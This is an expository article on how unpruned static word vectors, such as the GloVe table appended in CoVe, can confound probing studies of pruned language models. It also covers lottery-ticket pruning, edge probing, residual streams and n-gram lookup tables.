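# Static word embeddings as a confound in probing pruned language models

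## Word vectors, contextual encoders, probes and pruning

In natural language processing, a word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a model. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a word from its vector, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. They treat the classifier's score as a measure of how much information the vector holds about that property. Some researchers also prune the model, deleting a large share of its internal weights, and then probe it again to find out what information remains. The comparison is hard to interpret when a model's vectors have two parts, one from the pruned network and one from a fixed table of word vectors that the researchers left intact.

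### Static and contextual vectors

A static vector belongs to a word type, meaning the word as a vocabulary entry, and is the same wherever the word appears. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* writes a set of static vectors as a function v → h, which maps each word v to one vector h. In practice this is a lookup table. The best-known tables, word2vec and GloVe, derive from patterns of which words occur near one another in large amounts of text. A later one, fastText, also uses the letter sequences inside each word.

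A contextual encoder is a network that takes in a whole sentence and outputs one vector per token, where a token is a single occurrence of a word in a text. In the same notation, it is a function (w₁, …, w_N) → (h₁, …, h_N), so each vector can depend on every word in the sentence. The network is usually an LSTM, which processes the sentence in order and carries a running state, or a Transformer, which computes each position's vector directly from the other positions. Developers train it on a task with plenty of available text, such as predicting missing words or translating. ELMo and BERT are well-known examples. In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) built an older one, CoVe, by feeding fixed GloVe vectors into a translation network and appending the network's output to those vectors.

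In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) give the example of "blind", which is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". A GloVe table has one row for "blind", so a classifier that receives only this row must give the same answer for both sentences and get at least one wrong. A contextual encoder also takes in the preceding "is" or "can", so it can output a different vector for "blind" in each sentence.

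In the same pair, "love" changes from subject to direct object, and its static vector does not reflect the change. But "love", unlike "blind", is a noun both times, so a classifier that had learned to answer "noun" for "love" would be right both times without using context. A classifier's potential accuracy on a part-of-speech task when it sees only static vectors depends largely on how often words keep the same part of speech, as "love" does here.

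### Probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how probing works. The researcher takes a network already trained for another purpose, runs sentences through it, and stores the vectors from one layer. Human annotators have labelled every word in these sentences with the property of interest. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and scores it on sentences not used in training. Training adjusts only the classifier's parameters and leaves the network frozen, so the network cannot get better at the task during the measurement.

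The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the word's vector, A is a matrix with one row per possible label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags from the vectors of ELMo's first network layer, and 97.2 percent of its tags were correct. Many studies instead use a multi-layer perceptron, a small network with one or two hidden layers, which can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

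Researchers usually take a high score to show that the vectors encode the property, and a low one to show that the property is missing or not usable. Belinkov complains that the literature uses words like "quality", "readability" and "extractability" for this without defining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the narrower reading that has since become common. A high score shows that a classifier can decode the property from the vectors, but not whether the network uses it. Some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing. A low score is even weaker evidence, because the probe may not be expressive enough.

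Belinkov points out that nobody can call a probe's score, say 87.8, high or low without a reference point. Researchers have used the score from always guessing the most common label, the score on the same network with random weights, and the score on simpler vectors such as static ones. A lexical baseline uses the same probe, trained on static or input-layer vectors alone, as the reference point.

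A probe can also do well by memorising which tag each word takes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" straight to "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang measured how well probes can memorise by giving each word type a random tag, fixed across all sentences, and training probes to predict these tags from ELMo vectors. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The linear probe reached 71.2 percent accuracy and a perceptron with one hidden layer reached 92.8 percent, so a probe can identify a word quite easily even from its contextual vector.

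Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no real distinction between a probe that learns the task and a vector that contains the information, and that researchers should always use the best probe they can train because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the vector. That may be right as a claim about information, but the estimate does not show where in the vector the information is or which component put it there, which is what one wants to know after pruning.

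### Edge probing and its tasks

*What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a suite of probing tasks that recasts standard linguistic annotation problems into a single format. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans of words, and a label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked spans. It combines them into one fixed-length vector per span, using a learned weight for each word, and a two-layer perceptron then predicts yes or no for every possible label. The probe can therefore get information about the rest of the sentence only through the vectors inside the spans, and static vectors carry none.

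Three of the tasks matter most for pruning, and a sentence from Tenney and colleagues illustrates all three: "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand."

- In part-of-speech tagging the span is a single word. For "brand" the correct label is noun.
- In entity labelling the span is a name, and the probe must say what kind of thing it names. For "Disney" the correct label is organization.
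- In constituent labelling the span is a phrase from the sentence's grammatical analysis. For "is a global brand" the correct label is verb phrase.

Entity labelling is easier than named entity recognition, in which a system must find the names in a text before classifying them. In entity labelling, the annotation supplies the boundaries of the name, and the probe only has to choose the category. Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are therefore not comparable with those of systems that do both.

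Probes are scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of the labels the probe assigns that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). A task is local when the word or span itself mostly determines the label. Part-of-speech tagging and entity labelling are fairly local, while constituent labelling depends more on how words fit together.

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, a linear transformation trained to make the squared distance between two word vectors match the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. The probe is usually scored by the share of the tree's edges it recovers. Researchers still use it on large language models, as in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026).

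### Pruning and the lottery-ticket procedure

A neural network computes its output with weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Pruning permanently removes some of them. In magnitude pruning, the researcher ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero, assuming that weights close to zero contribute little. A mask is a list that records which weights were kept, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed.

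The original purpose was economy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that pruning can cut a network's parameter count by more than 90 percent without hurting its accuracy. They wanted to know whether one could train the small network from the start, and found that this works if the surviving weights begin from the right values. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Give the network random initial weights, and keep a copy of them.
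2. Train the network.
3. Mask a set percentage of the weights, choosing those with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its initial value from step 1.
5. Train the masked network again, and go back to step 3 to prune further.

Frankle and Carbin call the masked network with its original starting values a "winning ticket". In their experiments on Lenet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each round removed about 20 percent of the remaining weights, leaving roughly half of the network after three rounds and a fifth after seven. Lenet trained fastest at about a fifth of its original size, and its performance did not fall back to that of the full network until only 3.6 percent of the weights remained. When they kept the mask but drew new random starting values, the pruned network learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning, so the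 reset in step 4 is essential to the result.

One-shot pruning takes less compute because it goes through the steps only once. It also finds winning tickets, but larger ones than gradual pruning does. Gradual pruning needs a full training run per round, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scale among the open problems.

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) uses pruning to test why probes can recover parts of speech and parse trees from language models that were never taught grammar. One explanation is that a model has to rediscover such regularities to predict or translate text well. Another is that these models have far more parameters than their task requires, and the probes are reading information stored in the surplus. Pruning should distinguish between the two. If a pruned network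 still does its original task well but its probe scores collapse, the linguistic information was in weights that the task didn't need. If the scores hold up instead, the information survived along with the weights that the task needed, which favours rediscovery. Heavier pruning makes the network worse at its task, and the rediscovery account predicts that probe scores should fall as well.

The argument assumes that pruning weights by size removes what the training task does not need, which Nikoulina and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. More recent work suggests that pruning is less selective than that. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares language models before and after pruning with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many separate features. When magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of the weights of Google's Gemma 3, 76.0 percent of the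 rarest features survived but only 14.6 percent of the most frequent. Wanda, a pruning method that also takes the size of each weight's inputs into account, preserved the features up to 3.7 times better at the same level of pruning. A probe's results on a pruned model may therefore depend on the pruning method as well as on what the training task requires.

Nikoulina and colleagues also address the objection that a probe may learn the task by itself. They reply that they only compare scores from before and after pruning. The vectors have the same length and the probes have the same capacity in both cases, so a difference between two scores should reflect a difference between the vectors. This is a reasonable defence of the probe, but it does not help if part of the vector is identical in both models because the pruning never reached it.

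### Confounds

A confound is something other than the factor under study that could account for the result. If a school tries a new textbook on a class that also gets an extra hour of lessons each week, better marks do not show that the textbook works. Confounds are a familiar worry in probing. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses the term for large probes that learn the task themselves. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe can predict the correct tag by relying on frequency instead.

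When Nikoulina and colleagues pruned everything in CoVe except its table of GloVe vectors, its part-of-speech and entity scores hardly fell. A score that does not change under pruning may come from a part of the representation that nobody pruned, such as the GloVe vectors here. If it does, it is not evidence that the pruned network has kept any linguistic information.

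## The CoVe experiment: steady part-of-speech and entity scores under pruning

Nikoulina and colleagues tested whether models rediscover grammar because their training task requires it. They defined the amount of linguistic knowledge in a set of vectors as the score of a probe trained on them. This gave them an exact quantity to measure and let them avoid deciding whether part-of-speech tags and parse trees are what speakers really know. They pruned three models, including CoVe, and scored each one at every stage.

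### Models, data and pruning

The three models range from static vectors to a deep contextual encoder. SGNS (skip-gram with negative sampling) is the version of word2vec that learns static vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. CoVe's encoder is a two-layer LSTM that runs over the sentence in both directions. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained only to predict masked words. The team trained all three models themselves, using a small RoBERTa with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors.

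| | SGNS | CoVe | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | static vectors | two-layer LSTM | six-layer Transformer |
| Training task | predicting nearby words | English-to-German translation | predicting masked words |
| Training data | text8 (100 MB of Wikipedia) | IWSLT 2016 (TED talks) | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) |
| Pruning schedule | gradual | gradual | one-shot |
| Exempt from pruning | nothing | GloVe table | nothing |

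The TED data contain about 210,000 sentence pairs. McCann and colleagues had used them as the middle-sized of three datasets, the largest of which had roughly 7 million pairs. CoVe's GloVe table comes from 840 billion tokens of web text, so nearly all the text behind CoVe's vectors went into the table, which was not pruned.

The team pruned SGNS and CoVe round by round with the lottery-ticket procedure. They pruned RoBERTa in one shot at many separate rates, in steps of 2.5 percentage points up to 20 percent and 5 points from there to 70 percent, because they could run these jobs in parallel. In SGNS and RoBERTa they pruned the whole model, including the tables of word vectors. In CoVe they left the GloVe table unpruned to follow the original design, in which McCann and colleagues had kept it fixed during training. They did not make this choice with probing in mind. They also followed the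 original design in appending the GloVe vectors to the encoder's output before training the probe.

CoVe's pruning also covered the decoder, the half of the translation system that produces the German sentence and passes nothing to the probe. A pruning rate of 60 percent therefore need not mean that the encoder lost 60 percent of its weights.

### Probe scores before and after pruning

For the two contextual models the team used edge probing on OntoNotes 5.0, a standard annotated corpus, and the structural probe on an English treebank. These are the scores before any pruning:

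| Model | Entities | Part of speech | Constituents | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | .921 | .936 | .808 | .726 |
| RoBERTa | .932 | .951 | .808 | .719 |

The structural column gives the share of parse-tree edges recovered, and the other columns give F1. CoVe has two layers and was trained on TED talks, but it equals RoBERTa on constituents and is within about 1.5 points of it on every other measure.

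SGNS has no sentence-level vectors to probe, so the team scored it on two older tests that involve no trained classifier. One measures how well the similarity of word vectors correlates with human ratings of word similarity (.716 before pruning). The other measures accuracy in completing analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" (.332).

Pruning about 60 percent of the weights did not raise held-out loss much in any of the three models, and SGNS could be pruned by 80 percent. The team then plotted each pruned model's drop in probe score against its loss. In most cases, probe scores fell as loss rose, as the rediscovery account predicts. Constituent scores fell steeply and part-of-speech scores more slowly. The team attributed this difference to task difficulty, since a smaller model can solve a simpler task.

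CoVe's part-of-speech and entity scores hardly fell as pruning went on, whereas RoBERTa's did fall. Nikoulina and colleagues plot these drops but give no table of values, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. The two models also can't be matched by loss to compare them at the same level of damage because, as Nikoulina and colleagues warn, their losses come from different corpora, languages and vocabularies.

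### The GloVe explanation

Nikoulina and colleagues explain the steady scores in one sentence, which begins "We believe". CoVe's representations include unpruned GloVe vectors, which they say "by themselves already obtain good performance on the more local tasks", but they report no score for GloVe alone. They also report no results from probing the pruned encoder's output without the GloVe vectors, which would have shown directly whether the encoder had lost part-of-speech and entity information. Both experiments would be small compared with retraining a translation system after every round of pruning.

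GloVe could still explain the steady scores. In the original design, CoVe's vector has 900 numbers, 300 from GloVe and 600 from the encoder, and Nikoulina and colleagues also give their encoder's size as 600. With that design, a third of the vector is identical at every pruning level. Training a new probe for each pruned model lets the probe rely more on the GloVe numbers as the encoder's numbers get worse. If GloVe alone is enough to predict most part-of-speech and entity labels, pruning the encoder can lower the score only a little.

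The team's defence of their before-and-after comparisons therefore works only when a score falls. Since the GloVe part never changed, a real drop must come from the encoder. A steady score could mean either that the encoder kept the information or that the probe found it in GloVe.

The contrast with RoBERTa is weaker evidence for the GloVe explanation than it appears. The two models differ in depth, training task, training data and pruning schedule, and one-shot pruning tends to do more damage than gradual pruning at the same rate. Pruning also removed weights from RoBERTa's own table of word vectors. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) reports that whether the embeddings are pruned may be critical to how well a model handles data unlike its training data. RoBERTa's part-of-speech score may have dropped because pruning damaged its word table, in which case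 CoVe's advantage would come from having an intact table at the input, with or without GloVe appended at the output.

A comparison within CoVe avoids these differences, because the network, data and schedule are the same. Heavy pruning lowered CoVe's constituent and structural scores but hardly changed its part-of-speech and entity scores. So pruning did remove something from the encoder. The part-of-speech and entity scores may have held steady because of GloVe, or because these local tasks are easy.

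The same paper contains indirect evidence that static vectors hold the relevant information. In its second half the team approach the rediscovery hypothesis from the other side, by deleting a linguistic property from the vectors and measuring the harm to word prediction. They define

ρ = I[T; W] / H[W],

where H[W] is the amount of information in the text and I[T; W] is the amount that the annotation T shares with it. They prove that, once ρ is large enough, removing T from a word's vector raises the loss by at least roughly H[W]·ρ + c, with c a constant. In OntoNotes they estimate ρ at 0.42 for part of speech and 0.18 for entities. Removing part of speech did indeed do more harm, both in BERT (a rise in loss of 0.87, against 0.13 for entities) and in SGNS (2.04 against 1.33).

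These experiments did not include CoVe, but the SGNS results are relevant to it. The team also added a penalty to SGNS training to hide part of speech, which did not fully succeed. A probe still tagged 46.6 percent of words correctly, compared with 12.6 percent for always guessing the most common tag. If static vectors trained on 100 megabytes of text retain that much part-of-speech information after training designed to remove it, GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens should contain a good deal more. Measurements are needed to determine how much more, and whether it is enough to explain a score of .936.

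### Common and rare words

Nikoulina and colleagues also measured how the drop in part-of-speech accuracy varied with word frequency. They sorted tokens into five bins that each account for a similar share of the training text. The bin of most common tokens has five members, and the bin of rarest tokens has about 600,000. The rarer the token, the more pruning reduced its tagging accuracy. The model is presumably RoBERTa, since the group labels refer to masked language modelling.

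There are two ways to read this. Pruning may mostly damage the vectors of rare tokens. Or it may damage all of them, with the probe making up the loss for any token it met often enough while learning to tag. To tell these apart, the team separated tokens by their frequency in RoBERTa's training text and in the probe's own training data:

| Frequency in RoBERTa's training text | Frequency in the probe's training data | Number of tokens |
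|---|---|---|
| high | high | 153 |
| low | high | 66 |
| high | low | 235 |
| low | low | about 46,000 |

Accuracy stayed almost constant up to 40 percent pruning for tokens that were common in the probe's data, even if they were rare in RoBERTa's training text. It fell more for tokens that were rare in the probe's data, even if they were common in RoBERTa's training text. Up to 60 percent pruning, accuracy on these tokens depended little on how common they were in RoBERTa's training text, but at 70 percent it fell further for those that were rare in both. The team conclude that pruning removes information from tokens of every frequency, and that the probe can compensate for the loss when tokens are common in its own data.

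A probe can compensate for a damaged vector only if it can still identify the word. Pruning may make this harder in RoBERTa, but in CoVe the appended GloVe vector identifies the word equally well at every pruning level, so the probe can keep using the tags it has memorised. CoVe's accuracy on common words should therefore be even steadier than RoBERTa's, though the team did not publish the same breakdown for CoVe.

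### The least damaged CoVe models

CoVe has a further oddity, which an appendix takes up. Among the CoVe models with the lowest translation loss, no probe score tracks the loss at all. The team fitted a straight line to the drop in score against the loss for these models and tested whether its slope differed from zero. It did not differ significantly for any task:

| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Entities | .725 |
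| Part of speech | .306 |
| Constituents | .184 |
| Structural | .160 |

A p-value of .160 does not prove that the slope is zero, and even a real slope would be hard to detect across such a narrow range of losses. Still, GloVe probably doesn't explain why light pruning had no detectable effect on the constituent and parse-tree scores. Those scores fall under heavier pruning, so the encoder must contribute to them. The team suggests that the best CoVe models hold more information than the probe needs. That seems right, and it means CoVe's scores can be steady for different reasons under light and heavy pruning. Light pruning leaves the encoder with more than enough information for every task, but heavy pruning removes that surplus, and only the scores on local tasks stay high.

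The team checked whether F1 was too blunt to pick up the early losses. They used minimum description length (Voita and Titov, 2020), which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that a probe learns easily need fewer bits, so the measure reflects effort as well as final accuracy. On CoVe's constituents, they found an even wider range of models that they could not tell apart, with losses from 1.9 to 2.5. Over the whole range, the labels still needed fewer bits with better translation models. The team did not run the check on part of speech or entities. It would have been more informative about GloVe there, because a probe that had to fall back on GloVe might have reached the same F1 with more effort.

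### Scrambling the encoder on purpose

In another appendix Nikoulina and colleagues damage CoVe by a different route. They train the translation system with an extra penalty that pushes the angles between the encoder's vectors for nearby words, up to five positions apart, towards random values. A setting α controls the strength of the penalty:

total loss = translation loss + α · scrambling loss.

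They then run the structural probe. Its score falls much faster than it does under pruning, relative to the translation loss, so a CoVe model can translate almost as well as the best and still have mediocre parse-tree scores. This is awkward for the rediscovery hypothesis. They reply that training doesn't naturally lead to such a network, and that features of CoVe might explain the result.

One of these features is again the frozen GloVe table, which keeps a good static representation of each word. They do not explain how this would help, and the idea is less convincing here than in the pruning experiment, because the decoder in McCann and colleagues' design receives the encoder's output but no separate copy of the GloVe vectors. GloVe could therefore help translation only by passing through the scrambled encoder. Their other suggestion, that the decoder learns to undo the scrambling, is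 simpler. They say that drawing any conclusion would take more extensive experiments.

### Redundancy and easy tasks

The main alternative to the GloVe explanation is that the pruned encoder kept the information. It may have stored part of speech redundantly, so pruning removed some copies and left others. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) reports that core linguistic knowledge in large pretrained models is redundant and spread across the network, though the degree varies by model. After training on a further task, RoBERTa kept this knowledge mainly in its lower layers, while BERT also kept some higher up, so removing the bottom six layers hurt RoBERTa more. Those models are far larger than CoVe's two-layer LSTM, so we can infer little from them about how much redundancy CoVe has.

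Movva and Zhao (2020) provide a closer parallel in *Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers*. They pruned an English-to-German translation model in rounds and probed its encoder after each one. In each round they removed the smallest 20 percent of the remaining non-embedding weights and retrained the model. After seven rounds they had removed 79 percent of the non-embedding weights, but the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, had fallen only from 27.77 to 27.61.

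Part-of-speech accuracy showed no trend over the pruning rounds, even though these vectors had no GloVe embeddings appended. A flat part-of-speech curve therefore doesn't by itself show that static vectors, rather than the encoder, account for the accuracy. The scores also stayed above a GloVe baseline that Nelson Liu and colleagues published in 2019, so the pruned encoder was apparently still adding information beyond what the word alone gives. Movva and Zhao conclude that translation needs this information and that a model will keep it as long as it translates well. However, scores for coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) and for the meaning of prepositions began to drop at 56.5 percent pruning, and a larger probe could not recover them.

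The parallel covers only part of speech, because Movva and Zhao do not list entity recognition among the steady tasks. They also did not prune the embedding tables, so intact word information still entered the encoder. Because they stopped pruning soon after translation quality began to slip, their results match the lightly pruned CoVe models, where every score is steady. These results offer little evidence about heavy pruning, where CoVe's scores on local tasks diverge from the others.

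The team's point about simple tasks could also explain the steady scores, since a badly pruned encoder may still be able to tag nouns and verbs. This explanation fits part of speech better than entities. When Nikoulina and colleagues probed RoBERTa at intervals during training, part-of-speech and parsing scores were near their best after 30 to 60 passes over the data, but entity scores kept improving for much longer. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2020), who found that entity labelling takes far more training text than most syntactic tasks. Entity labelling is therefore not easy to learn, but CoVe's entity score was about as steady as its part-of-speech score.

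CoVe's encoder was trained on only 210,000 sentence pairs of TED talks, which gave it little chance to learn which names are companies and which are cities. CoVe still scored .921 on entities before pruning. Much of that knowledge very likely came from GloVe, though it is unclear whether the probe got it from the appended GloVe vectors or from the encoder's output, which the network also computes from GloVe. The GloVe explanation is therefore the most plausible of the three for entities. For part of speech, all three explanations predict the same flat curve, and only separate probes of GloVe and the encoder could distinguish them.

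The answer affects how strongly CoVe supports the rediscovery hypothesis. Nikoulina and colleagues cite two patterns as evidence for it: heavily compressed models keep good probe scores while they still perform well, and scores fall as the loss rises. On CoVe's local tasks, GloVe could be supplying the good scores, which would make the evidence for the first pattern look stronger than it is. GloVe would then also hide a real fall in scores, so the evidence for the second pattern would look too weak.

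No one seems to have repeated the experiment independently. Maxat Tezekbayev, one of the co-authors, reused it in a May 2022 master's thesis, with the same scores for SGNS and CoVe. The thesis leaves out RoBERTa, and with it the contrast that needed explaining. It does not mention GloVe's role in the steady scores, and it reports no probe of GloVe alone or of the encoder alone.

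## How fixed word vectors reach the probe

CoVe's probe receives the GloVe vector and the encoder's output side by side, so it can use either one. Other models combine the two before the probe receives them, and the method of combination affects how much of the static vector a probe can recover after pruning.

### Concatenation

McCann and colleagues call their encoder the MT-LSTM, because it comes from a machine-translation system. For a sequence of words w, they define

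CoVe(w) = MT-LSTM(GloVe(w))

w̃ = [GloVe(w); CoVe(w)]

where the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The LSTM contributes 300 numbers per word from each reading direction, 600 in all. With the 300 from GloVe, w̃ has 900.

In these equations "CoVe" means only the encoder's output. Tenney and colleagues use the name for all 900 numbers, and Nikoulina and colleagues also append GloVe before probing. A reader who goes by the original definition could easily think a score for w̃ measures the encoder alone.

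This design feeds GloVe vectors to the LSTM encoder and also gives them to the probe directly, alongside the encoder's output. Pruning the LSTM changes how it transforms the vectors it receives, but can't affect the ones that go directly to the probe.

McCann and colleagues appended GloVe because they wanted to improve systems for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, which usually took GloVe vectors as input. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, adding the output of the encoder trained on the largest translation dataset raised F1 from 76.0 to 79.5. They concluded that the encoder's information complements GloVe's. All their CoVe systems included GloVe, though, so the comparison measures how much the encoder adds to GloVe, not how well it does without it.

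The consequences for a linear probe follow from simple algebra. Write g for a word's GloVe vector and h for the encoder's output. The probe multiplies the joined vector by a matrix W with 900 columns. Call the first 300 columns W_g and the other 600 W_h. Then

W[g; h] + b = W_g g + W_h h + b.

If training sets W_h to zero, the probe becomes exactly a linear probe on GloVe. In the extreme case, pruning would set every weight and bias in the LSTM to zero. The LSTM would then output h = 0 for every word, but the probe would still receive g in full.

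The same argument applies to edge probing, although its probe is more complicated. The probe first applies a learned linear projection that reduces each vector to 256 numbers. This projection splits into a GloVe part and an encoder part. If the encoder part's weights are all zero, the later steps use only GloVe, and the probe becomes the one Tenney and colleagues use for their lexical baseline.

Tenney and colleagues also built concatenated vectors, which they call "cat" features, for BERT and for GPT, OpenAI's left-to-right Transformer. Each vector joins the top layer's output to the model's own input embedding, giving 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers for GPT and the smaller BERT, and 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 for the larger BERT. Half of each vector is therefore static, compared with a third in CoVe.

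The static half of a "cat" vector differs from a GloVe vector in two ways. First, it may represent only a piece of a word, because these models split rarer words. In Tenney and colleagues' example, one tokenizer divides "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples", so the probe has to combine two static vectors to identify the word. Second, the model learned these vectors during its own training, so they are part of its weights. Pruning the whole model will therefore damage them too, unless the researcher exempts them.

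### Learned mixing of layers

ELMo has three layers. Layer 0 is a convolutional network that computes a vector from a word's characters, and layers 1 and 2 are LSTMs that process the sentence. Layer 0 has no access to the other words, so a given spelling always produces the same vector. This vector is therefore static, although the model computes it instead of looking it up in a table.

Researchers usually combine the three layers into one vector before probing. For the word at position i, Tenney and colleagues compute

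e_i = γ(s₀h₀,ᵢ + s₁h₁,ᵢ + s₂h₂,ᵢ)

where each h is one layer's vector, each s is that layer's weight, and γ scales the result. They train γ and the three weights together with the probe, separately for each task, and freeze the rest of ELMo. The result has 1,024 numbers, the same as each layer.

If training drives s₁ and s₂ to zero, the probe receives only the static vector from layer 0. Pruning that damages the LSTMs makes training more likely to lower these weights, because the upper layers then contribute less to the right answer. Layer 0 itself stays intact unless the researcher also prunes the character network.

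Mixing gives the probe less freedom than concatenation does, because each layer has a single weight that applies to every word and to all 1,024 positions in the vector. The probe therefore can't take some numbers from layer 0 and others from layer 2, or use context only for ambiguous words. If the damaged upper layers still hold something useful, training has to set one balance between them and layer 0 for the whole task. But the probe can always use layer 0 alone, so the static vector remains available no matter how damaged the upper layers are.

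The learned weights are easy to inspect, and a rise in s₀ after pruning would suggest that the probe had come to rely on layer 0. But the weights can be misleading, because a layer with small vector values needs a larger weight to have the same effect as a layer with large ones, and pruning can change the size of a layer's output.

Tenney and colleagues applied the same method to BERT and GPT, under the name "mix" features. For a 12-layer model, it combines 13 vectors, one from each layer plus the input embedding. Mixing scored 1 to 3 F1 points higher on average than concatenation ("cat"). The gap was larger on constituents, where the larger BERT scored 87.0 with "mix" and 80.1 with "cat". Tenney and colleagues attribute the gain to the middle layers, which "cat" leaves out. Both methods still give the probe access to the static vectors, as they note, so choosing the better-scoring one does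 not remove the confound.

### The residual stream

Probing only a Transformer's top layer doesn't fully avoid static vectors, because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. The running total is called the residual stream.

Let x₀ be the embedding of a token, and let u₁ to u_L be the updates from the model's L layers. After the first layer the stream holds x₀ + u₁, after the second it holds x₀ + u₁ + u₂, and at the top it holds

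x_L = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L.

The updates depend on other words in the sentence, while the embedding x₀ depends only on the token, plus its position in models that add position information at the input. If pruning removed every weight that produces the updates, each u would be zero and x_L would equal x₀, apart from the rescaling that transformers apply when they normalise these vectors. CoVe's LSTM has no path that carries the embedding around its weights, so its own output would be zero if they were all removed.

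Researchers still probe the residual stream in current models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), for instance, uses the final layer's residual stream as its baseline for probes of Qwen3 and Llama 3.

Static information in a sum is harder to use than static information in a concatenated vector. A linear probe on the top of the stream computes

W x_L + b = W x₀ + W(u₁ + … + u_L) + b.

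The same matrix W multiplies both parts, so the probe can't remove the updates and keep the embedding. To use the embedding, it needs directions in which the embedding is informative and the updates are small or predictable.

Adding an update to a word's embedding can hide information that concatenating the two would preserve. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and a damaged network adds an update that varies unpredictably between −3 and +3. If a noun's update is −2, concatenation gives (+1, −2), and the probe can ignore the second number. Addition gives −1, the same as for a verb with no update. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes it easier to keep the embedding and the update separate but does not guarantee it. A layer can also erase part of the embedding by adding its negative.

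Pruning a Transformer can therefore make the static embedding either easier or harder to read. If pruning shrinks the updates, the embedding makes up more of the total and becomes easier to read. If it leaves large updates that no longer carry useful information, they can obscure the embedding. Concatenation and layer mixing always let the probe use the static vector alone, but a sum doesn't. The static explanation is thus weaker for a pruned Transformer than for CoVe, and a steady score after pruning can't be attributed to the embedding without a measurement.

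Some newer models keep several residual streams and mix them between layers. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the update for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4, as

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

where X_l holds the parallel streams, F_l is the layer, and A_l, B_l and C_l are mixing weights that the model computes for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a slight variant. If every F_l outputs zero, only the B terms remain, and each stream ends as a weighted combination of the streams at the start. If those all began as copies of the token embedding, each would end as a multiple of it. The static path therefore survives in this design, but the sentence can influence the weights along it.

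### N-gram tables in recent language models

Several recent language models contain large tables of learned vectors in addition to the usual input embeddings. Looking up a row takes very little computation, so a table adds capacity cheaply. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) gives a general form for these designs:

h′ = h + R(h, e(x))

Here h is the model's current hidden state, e(x) is the set of rows retrieved for the input, and R is the operation that combines them. The model computes the row addresses directly from the input tokens, so the rows are fixed for a given text, but R can make their effect depend on context.

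Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram, a table that DeepSeek has since built into a released model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and Engram retrieves vectors for the n-grams that end at the current token:

1. Map tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation to a single identifier.
2. Form the two-token and three-token sequences that end at the current position.
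3. Apply eight hash functions to each sequence, use the results as row numbers, and join the retrieved rows into one vector e.
4. Compare e with the hidden state h to get a gate α, a number between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply a projection of e by α, pass the result through a short convolution over nearby positions, and add it to the residual stream.

The gate in step 4 is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

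where W_K is a learned matrix, d is the length of the hidden state, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The gate should close when the retrieved vector does not fit the context, for example because two n-grams happen to share a row.

These vectors are static per n-gram, not per word. A GloVe table has one row for "blind", but Engram can retrieve different rows for "is blind" and "can blind", so it could in principle separate the adjective from the verb without any help from the network. A lexical baseline trained on single-word vectors would then understate what the table provides, and a fair baseline would have to use e itself. Step 1, however, maps "Apple" and "apple" to the same rows, so the table loses a clue about named entities that the ordinary input embedding can keep.

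The gate makes the result contextual only to a limited extent. Since α is a single number, it changes the added vector's length but not its direction, so a probe can still read a label from the direction as long as the gate is open enough. Cheng and colleagues' main models have four parallel streams with a separate gate for each, but the same vector goes into all four. The convolution in step 5 blurs the direction somewhat by bringing in neighbouring positions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* leaves the convolution out, while the version in Qwen's models keeps it, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

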